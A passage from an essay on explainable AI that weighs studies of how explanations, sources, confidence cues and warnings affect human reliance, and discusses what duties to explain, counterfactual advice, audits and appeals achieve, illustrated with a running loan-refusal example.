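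A 30-second wait on each file adds 50 minutes to every 100 files. If the officer decides before seeing the score, the lender gets a second opinion but saves no labour. That may be reasonable for a mortgage, but few lenders would accept it for a small overdraft. The officer can at least compare his decision with the score and reopen the files where they disagree.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

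Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes a more radical change, which he calls evaluative AI. The system would help people examine the options they are considering by giving evidence for and against each, instead of recommending a decision and defending it. A doctor who suspects one disease could ask what supports it, what counts against it and how a rival diagnosis compares. She would have no recommendation to accept without thinking. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be better when an organisation makes very large numbers of decisions.

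Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system with a measure called the weight of evidence. For the hypothesis that an applicant will repay, the weight of a fact is

ln(share of repayers with the fact ÷ share of defaulters with the fact)

If 17% of the borrowers who repaid had missed a payment, against 28% of those who defaulted, a missed payment has a weight of ln(0.17/0.28) ≈ −0.50, which counts against the applicant. If 80% of the repayers and 50% of the defaulters had kept the same job for two years, a steady job has a weight of ln(0.80/0.50) ≈ 0.47 in the applicant's favour. The officer would see both figures and have to weigh them himself.

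In their experiments, people with this evidence decided more accurately and relied less on the AI than people who got a recommendation or only an explanation. They also rejected slightly more good advice than the people with a recommendation. Since accuracy rose, they can't merely have become more sceptical. But *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports that a similar design did not improve decisions, because participants looked at the evidence for and against only superficially. In the exam study by Palod and colleagues, arguments on both sides also made readers more cautious without clearly improving their judgement.

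Taking away the recommendation doesn't guarantee that people think harder. They may glance at the two lists and go with the longer one. The lists also contain only information the system has, so the applicant's parental leave would still be missing.

### Sources and passages from them

Sources can help people check a language model's factual answers, as a drawn route helps them check the solution to a maze. Kim and colleagues' *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while clickable sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they noticed that an explanation contradicted itself. Readers can easily spot a contradiction from the text alone, but designers can't rely on this because a wrong explanation may be consistent.

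*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that people clicked on those sources only 22% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues therefore suspect that much of the benefit came from how credible the links looked. Kim and colleagues had chosen the sources themselves to make sure they were accurate, but a chatbot whose links lead to irrelevant or mistaken pages could gain the same credibility.

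Warren and colleagues tested whether people would read the evidence if it was on the same page as the AI's verdict. They gave 208 people eight claims to fact-check, each with an AI's verdict, its certainty and two documents that opened with a click. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants accepted the AI's verdict in 73% of the cases where it was right and 36% of those where it was wrong, so their ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones (d′) was about 1.0. Adding a written explanation of the verdict, or of the AI's uncertainty, barely changed this.

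The explanations changed how people checked. Of those who saw only the verdict and the certainty, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with written explanations. Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show whether the documents protected people from the persuasive effect of the explanations. Participants also chose between using the verdict and doing "more research", and rejecting a right verdict is easy when somebody else will do the research.

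Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared different ways of supplying evidence and recorded the time each took. They gave 162 people answers that a language model had supposedly extracted from three news articles about endangered animals, and 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full articles. Another had the three paragraphs that a search method had picked as most relevant to each answer. The last group had an explanation by a language model. The researchers report overall accuracy and how often people accepted answers, from which the share of wrong answers accepted follows:

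wrong answers accepted = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.30) ÷ 0.60

| Support | Seconds per answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 91% | 26% | 2.0 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 84% | 19% | 1.9 |
| Written explanation | 25.4 | 98% | 60% | 1.8 |

People who read the explanations were fastest and missed most of the mistakes, yet overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. The groups also had similar values of d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, so the formats mainly changed how willing people were to accept an answer. Over 100 answers, people given paragraphs would take about 13 minutes longer than people given explanations and accept about 12 fewer wrong answers, but they would also reject about 10 more right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the use, though it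 clearly is for a table of drug doses.

Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. A system that actually looked for errors might do better. Still, a chatbot asked to defend its own answer does much the same thing as the model in this experiment. For short facts, such as where a study took place, the kind of support made no difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the full article did better than those with the explanation, probably because such answers draw on more of the text.

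### Confidence, warnings and known weaknesses

A system's overall accuracy is quick to read, but it is the same for every output, so it can't help readers pick out the wrong ones. If it is high, it also gives them a good reason to check less. Stating the system's confidence in each output could help, provided that the system is right less often when it is less confident. Warren and colleagues chose claims for which this wasn't true, and people still followed the AI more often when it was certain (63% of the time) than when it wasn't (47%). For chatbots, words may work better than percentages. Irons and colleagues cite research in which phrases like "I'm not sure" lowered people's trust and made them more accurate.

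The warnings that many companies put below their chatbots seem to have very little effect. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to chatbots offered by companies and public bodies. In one experiment, the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" had no effect on how far medical students followed its diagnoses. In another, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less likely to believe particular falsehoods. People who ask an airline's chatbot about a refund are trying to get the refund, and a warning that any answer may be wrong doesn't tell them which answers to check.

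Describing where a system tends to fail is more promising. In a study reported by Blanchard and colleagues, Cabrera and co-authors gave people such descriptions for three kinds of task. People became better at detecting errors and relied on the AI more appropriately. The loan model illustrates why this could work. Of the 1,000 refused applicants in the earlier example, 350 would repay, including 80 of the 100 back from parental leave. If the officer reopens 100 refusals at random, he will find about 35 people who would repay. If the lender tells him that the model underestimates people returning from leave, and he reopens those 100 files instead, he will find 80 in the same time.

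Blanchard and colleagues know of no study that varies the subject of the answers, so nobody has shown that people check more in areas they know to be error-prone. A lender can only describe the weaknesses it has found. An officer who has learned to look for parental leave may check everything else less carefully, and could become worse at noticing problems the lender hasn't described.

Blanchard and colleagues also point out that researchers rarely measure checking. Most record whether people followed the output and infer from that whether they checked it. But someone may doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and miss the error. In the chatbot conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, 28.7% of users' replies to claims they could have checked counted as scrutiny. These replies were unevenly spread, and in the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations, users questioned at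 least 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2%). This may be partly because technical help takes less effort to check, since a user who runs a piece of code soon sees whether it works.

The same records suggest that chatbots rarely give people anything to check. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The method for detecting these appeals was imprecise, but after a rough correction the appeals still outnumbered the addresses by about 16 to 1. Users were more likely to question an answer when it included an address, and a little more likely when it expressed uncertainty. Neither finding shows that the address or the wording caused the questions, because people who are already suspicious may ask for links.

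The disclosures best supported by evidence give the reader a particular place to look, such as a source, a route or a kind of case, but people don't necessarily like them best. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people a language model's reasoning in six layouts and planted mistakes in some of the reasoning. Participants preferred layouts that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they found the mistakes more easily in a plain sequence of steps. With the layouts they preferred, they also raised more false alarms and often reported high trust and little willingness to verify. A company that chose its format by customer preference could easily pick one that makes mistakes harder to find.

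## Whether a duty to explain protects people

Lawmakers who require explanations hope that users will make better decisions, that someone will notice discrimination, and that people like the refused applicant can contest a decision or get a better result next time. A duty to explain could achieve one of these aims and fail at the others.

### Explaining always or only sometimes

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tried to estimate the value of a general duty to explain in medicine. They gave 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital fifteen exam questions each, for a total of 3,855 decisions. Each question described a patient and listed five medicines, one of which was right. The students divided 100 points among the medicines according to how likely they thought each was to be right, then saw advice from the language model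 GPT-4o and divided the points again. Half of the students also saw the model's reasons. The advice was right 73% of the time, while the students had averaged about 62% on similar questions without help.

| Advice | Points on the right medicine, no reasons | Points on the right medicine, with reasons | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87.4 | 93.7 | +6.3 |
| Wrong | 14.3 | 9.4 | −4.9 |

The average gain is 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9, or about 3.3 points. As with the lay people judging moles, the reasons seem mainly to have made the students follow the advice more closely, whether or not it was right. Students who first answered correctly and then received wrong advice lost the most. They put 35.7 points on the right medicine after advice without reasons, but only 21.3 after advice with reasons.

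Some students saw probabilities for the model's top two choices instead of a single recommendation. When the advice was wrong, adding reasons lowered their scores by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the other students. Khanna and colleagues conclude that stating uncertainty makes explanations more harmful, but the 3.5-point difference has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so it could easily be chance. Among students who saw reasons, those given probabilities still did better when the advice was wrong (11.6 points) than those given a single recommendation (7.3).

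Khanna and colleagues then compared always explaining with two selective policies. One would show the model's reasons only when it was very confident, which covered 52% of cases. The other would show reasons only to students whose first answers were below the median. The researchers report gains of 4.4 and 4.7 points for these policies, against 3.3 for always explaining, and conclude that it is often best to withhold explanations.

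The comparison contains a mistake. The 4.4 points are the average gain in the 52% of cases where the model gives reasons, and the 4.7 points are the average gain among the weaker half of the students. Nobody else gains anything under these policies. Averaged over all cases, the gains are

confident cases only: 0.52 × 4.4 ≈ 2.3

weaker students only: 0.50 × 4.7 ≈ 2.4

so always explaining does better than either. The stronger half of the students must have gained about 1.9 points on average, which they would lose under the second policy. Only one of the four groups that Khanna and colleagues distinguish was worse off with reasons, by 0.7 points. These were students who were good but unsure of themselves. If they made up a quarter of all students, withholding reasons from them alone would raise the average gain by only about 0.2 points.

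The dollar figures are even weaker, and they don't help in deciding what the law should require. Khanna and colleagues multiply each gain by 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year worldwide and by $11,000 per error, a cost they take from a study of American malpractice claims. They value always explaining at $1.82 billion a year and the better selective policy at $2.59 billion. But the calculation for always explaining, 0.033 × 500 million × $11,000, gives about $182 billion, a hundred times their figure. The method also assumes that every mistake costs the same in every country, and that students answering exam questions behave like doctors treating patients. It counts each point a student moves to the right medicine as a fraction of an avoided error, although a student who goes from 60 points to 66 would prescribe the same medicine.

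They present the study as evidence against the EU's AI Act, which they think requires an explanation with every output, but Article 13 requires less than that.

Even if selective explaining had led to better decisions on average, that wouldn't show that a lender may refuse to explain a decision to an applicant. Better decisions about other people don't make up for the harm to an applicant whose record wrongly shows a missed payment. Explaining only confident outputs would also deny reasons to the people whose outputs were least certain, who have the best grounds for asking.

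The officer and the applicant also need explanations at different times. If seeing a model's reasons makes officers worse at catching errors, the lender can withhold the reasons until the officer has decided, then send them to the applicant. Khanna and colleagues accept that transparency helps with audits, bias detection and appeals, but say these benefits have to be weighed against worse decisions. Lenders can often avoid this trade-off. It is harder to avoid for the woman who asks a chatbot about her rash, because the text that has to inform her might also mislead her.

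### Spotting a biased model

People often say that explanations help users notice and correct a model's discrimination. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) tested this with 600 online participants in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Each participant read fourteen short biographies, with an AI recommendation for each, and decided whether the person described was a professor or a teacher. Recruiters use software for similar tasks when searching for candidates online, and it has often misidentified the occupations of women in male-dominated jobs.

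The researchers trained two simple models. One used words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used words that predict gender, including "husband" and "wife", but also "dance" and "engineering". They then picked biographies on which the models agreed, so all participants got the same fourteen recommendations. One group saw no explanation, while the others saw highlights on the words that most influenced one model or the other.

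Eight recommendations were right. The six wrong ones all followed the stereotype: the AI called three women professors teachers and three men teachers professors.

| Highlighted words | Accuracy | Fairness rating of the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5% | Not asked |
| Job-related | 56.9% | 3.53 |
| Gendered | 58.0% | 2.54 |

Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an article from the University of Texas, that participants whose explanations showed gendered words thought the AI less fair than those who saw job-related words, and overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often. But they were no better at picking out the wrong recommendations than participants who saw no explanation, and the differences in accuracy were well within chance. Participants who rated the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations and those who rated it fairest overrode 31%, but neither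 group was better at choosing which ones to override.

The study's design helps explain why suspicion didn't improve accuracy. Twelve of the fourteen recommendations fitted the stereotype, and six of those were wrong. Someone who concluded that the AI was sexist and reversed all twelve would have got eight of the fourteen right, the same as someone who accepted everything. Users who know that a model is biased can't tell from that alone which of its outputs are wrong, so participants had to look for other evidence in the biography.

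Suspicion did change who was misclassified. Without explanations, participants misclassified 41.3% of the women professors as teachers, but only 21.9% of the men, a gap of about 19 points. Highlighting gendered words reduced the gap to 9.7 points, partly because participants misclassified more of the men, while highlighting job-related words widened it. Schoeffer and colleagues regard equal error rates as a kind of fairness, so by their measure highlighting gendered words helped. But someone who thinks fairness means judging each person correctly would see little benefit in spreading the mistakes more evenly.

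The result with job-related words is more worrying. A model that never uses gendered words can still make all the stereotyped mistakes, and its explanations will look reasonable. A lender could therefore reassure its officers about a discriminatory model, without telling them anything false, by showing them that the model used inputs that seem legitimate.

The participants were lay people, and the researchers chose ambiguous biographies on which the AI made many mistakes in one direction, so the size of these effects wouldn't carry over to a lender. But comparing the AI's labels with the true occupations would have revealed the bias, even without knowing which words the model used. On these biographies, the AI mislabelled three of the four women professors and none of the three men.

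### Following the lender's advice

Explanations might be more useful to the refused applicant herself. Counterfactual explanations are meant to give her recourse by showing her what to change to get a different decision. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that such advice depends on assumptions that people easily overlook.

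One assumption is that a person can change one input without affecting her others. Suppose the lender's formula also took 0.25 off the score of anyone who had been in their job for less than a year. The applicant has been in hers for five years, so the lender's letter doesn't mention this rule. It correctly states that she would have passed with a higher income. She finds a better-paid job and applies again. The higher income removes the low-income penalty and the joint penalty, which would raise her score to 0.70, but the new job takes off 0.25. Her score is 0.45, and the lender refuses her again. If she had waited for a raise instead, she would have passed.

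Software that looks for the smallest change that would reverse a decision also has to compare unlike things, such as income and years in a job, and it usually does so by how much each varies in the training data. Barocas and colleagues point out that $5,000 of income could be equivalent to a year of employment in one lender's data, and $10,000 in another's. The two lenders might then give the same person different advice. Neither scale reflects how hard the changes would be for her. She may be able to raise her income quickly, or she may be ill or caring for a parent. She may also have a good reason to ignore advice to stay in her job, such as an offer of a new one with better health insurance.

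The advice can also go out of date, because lenders retrain their models. A borrower who needs a year to repair her record may return to a different formula or a higher cut-off. Barocas and colleagues report a proposal by Wachter and her co-authors that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the stated change gets the loan even if the model has changed since. This would make the advice worth following, but it would also commit lenders to some loans that their newer models predict will fail. A promise that lasts perhaps a year seems more realistic. Even then, an applicant may qualify with two to four years in a job but not with five, so if she waits too long she would no longer qualify.

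A lender also sets a loan's interest rate, and an applicant may want the loan only if the rate is low. The letter might tell her how to qualify at a high rate and leave her to assume that this is the best she can get. Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender could choose the rate that earns it the most. Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh have likewise warned about explanations chosen to suit the explainer. This discretion differs from the choice among reasons because the lender influences what the applicant does next.

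Advice on what to change can also differ from the reasons for a decision. If the lender lists only what the applicant could easily change, she may never learn that something she can't change counted most. Barocas and colleagues give race as an example, and note that leaving it out would defeat the purpose of a credit law that Congress passed to prevent discrimination.

To give really useful advice, a lender would have to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, and Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in collecting this information in the name of her autonomy. People tell such things to their lawyers, who have a duty to act in their clients' interest, but a lender has no such duty to the applicant. An easier solution is to let the applicant choose among several counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) recommended offering more than one,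 and suggested calculating changes in income together with changes in career so that the advice is realistic.

Barocas and colleagues reply that people could eventually reconstruct the model from enough counterfactuals or an interactive calculator, and that lenders will resist this. Four queries would be enough to reconstruct the loan formula. A model with forty inputs would require a great many, and a lender could limit each applicant to changes in her own file. The objection is stronger against a public calculator than against a letter with three options.

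### Rights that people have to use

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think that requiring organisations to disclose information is usually a mistake, whatever the subject. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, says that mandated disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". He has in mind fine print and the terms that everybody clicks past. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Schneider and Ben-Shahar, 2010) blames the politics that produce these laws, the incentives of those who must disclose, and other people's limited ability to use what they receive. They want policymakers to decide instead which problems need a serious response, and *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2015) adds that policymakers should then ask which response would help.

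*Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, argues that critics of mandatory disclosure go too far, because it often does seem to work. Weil and colleagues found that many disclosure policies fail, but that a policy can work if people notice the information and act on it.

Their criticism fits some AI disclosures much better than others. A notice that a chatbot is a chatbot, or a warning that it can make mistakes, is close to the fine print that Ben-Shahar ridicules. But an applicant has a good reason to read a refusal letter, which arrives when she has just lost something she wanted, concerns only her, and can be two sentences long. The point about incentives still applies fully to refusal letters, because the lender writes the letter and saves money if she doesn't object.

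A related criticism concerns rights that individuals must enforce themselves. Edwards and Veale (2017, quoted in Wasserman Rozen et al.) warn of a "transparency fallacy", arguing that a right to explanation may be neither necessary nor sufficient for holding organisations to account, and may at worst fob people off with a remedy "of little practical use". For example, the Austrian phone customer CK was still seeking her explanation more than five years after a court ruled for her.

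Supporters of the right reply that people need explanations to contest decisions meaningfully. That can be true even if Edwards and Veale are right about accountability in general. An explanation can help a loan applicant dispute an error without making the lender honest with other applicants.

The two kinds of protection can also help each other. In the earlier example, the lender refused 100 applicants who had just returned from parental leave, 80 of whom would have repaid. Suppose the letter names low income as a reason and ten of them write back to mention their leave. If the lender reconsiders and accepts those ten, it will gain about eight good borrowers, and about 72 others who would have repaid will still have no loan. That is a poor result for a right meant to protect all 100. But ten letters with the same story also suggest that the form lacks a question. If someone at the lender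 notices and adds it, the lender can reach the other 90 too.

Lenders have little reason to look for such patterns unless they have to. A law could require them to record how many people ask for an explanation, how many object and how many refusals they reverse, and to report this to a regulator. Then legislators could see whether people use the right. A reversal rate near zero could mean either that the model makes few mistakes or that the lender ignores objections.

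### Audits, error rates, review and appeal

Other protections catch different mistakes. The table applies them to four faults in the lender's system that have come up before.

| Fault | Reasons sent to the applicant | Published error rates | Independent audit | Human review or appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false missed payment in one file | Good chance, if she can object | None | Small, unless the auditor checks records | Good chance, if she can supply proof |
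| Parental leave treated as ordinary low income | Some chance, if she mentions it | Only with separate figures for that group | Good chance, if the auditor tests that group | Good chance, if the reviewer asks |
| Women refused more often than equally reliable men | None | Good chance | Good chance | Almost none |
| A penalty for applying at night | Good chance, if it is a main reason | None | Good chance | Some chance |

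The third row is the clearest case for looking beyond individual explanations. Suppose a lender refuses 30% of women and 24% of equally reliable men. Every refused woman gets a letter with true, ordinary reasons, so no single letter looks wrong. Even a campaign group with 100 women's files and 100 comparable men's files couldn't be sure the gap was real, because the margin of error on the difference would be about 12 points. With 1,000 of each, the margin would be about 4 points, smaller than the 6-point gap. Only the lender, a regulator or an auditor with access is likely to have that many files.

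Published error rates have weaknesses too, since some of them have to be estimates and the lender chooses the method. An auditor can check that method and test the model by changing one input at a time. But an auditor whom the lender picks and pays may look less closely than a regulator would, so it matters who appoints the auditor and who can read the report. Neither published rates nor an audit gives a refused applicant a decision about her own case, and she may have been refused by mistake even if the lender's error rates are low.

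Human review gives her such a decision, but the model can sway the reviewer too. Khanna's students all gave their own answer before they saw the advice, and many still switched from a right answer to a wrong one. An officer who sees the model's score and reasons while reviewing a refusal is in a similar position. It would be safer for him to decide without the score, as in the insurance scheme Buijsman described, and to review some files the model approved as well, so that he can't tell which ones it refused.

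If a careful review takes twenty minutes, a lender would need more than 330 hours to review 1,000 refusals. If it reviewed only the refusals that people appealed, and 50 people did, it would need about 17 hours, but this would protect only people who know they have something to dispute. As a compromise, the lender could review every appeal and a random sample of the other refusals. If reviewers reversed the sampled refusals nearly as often as the appealed ones, the lender would know that many people with good cases weren't appealing.

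Unlike an audit, an appeal also depends on the applicant knowing the reasons for the decision. An applicant can learn from two sentences in a letter which fact is worth disputing.
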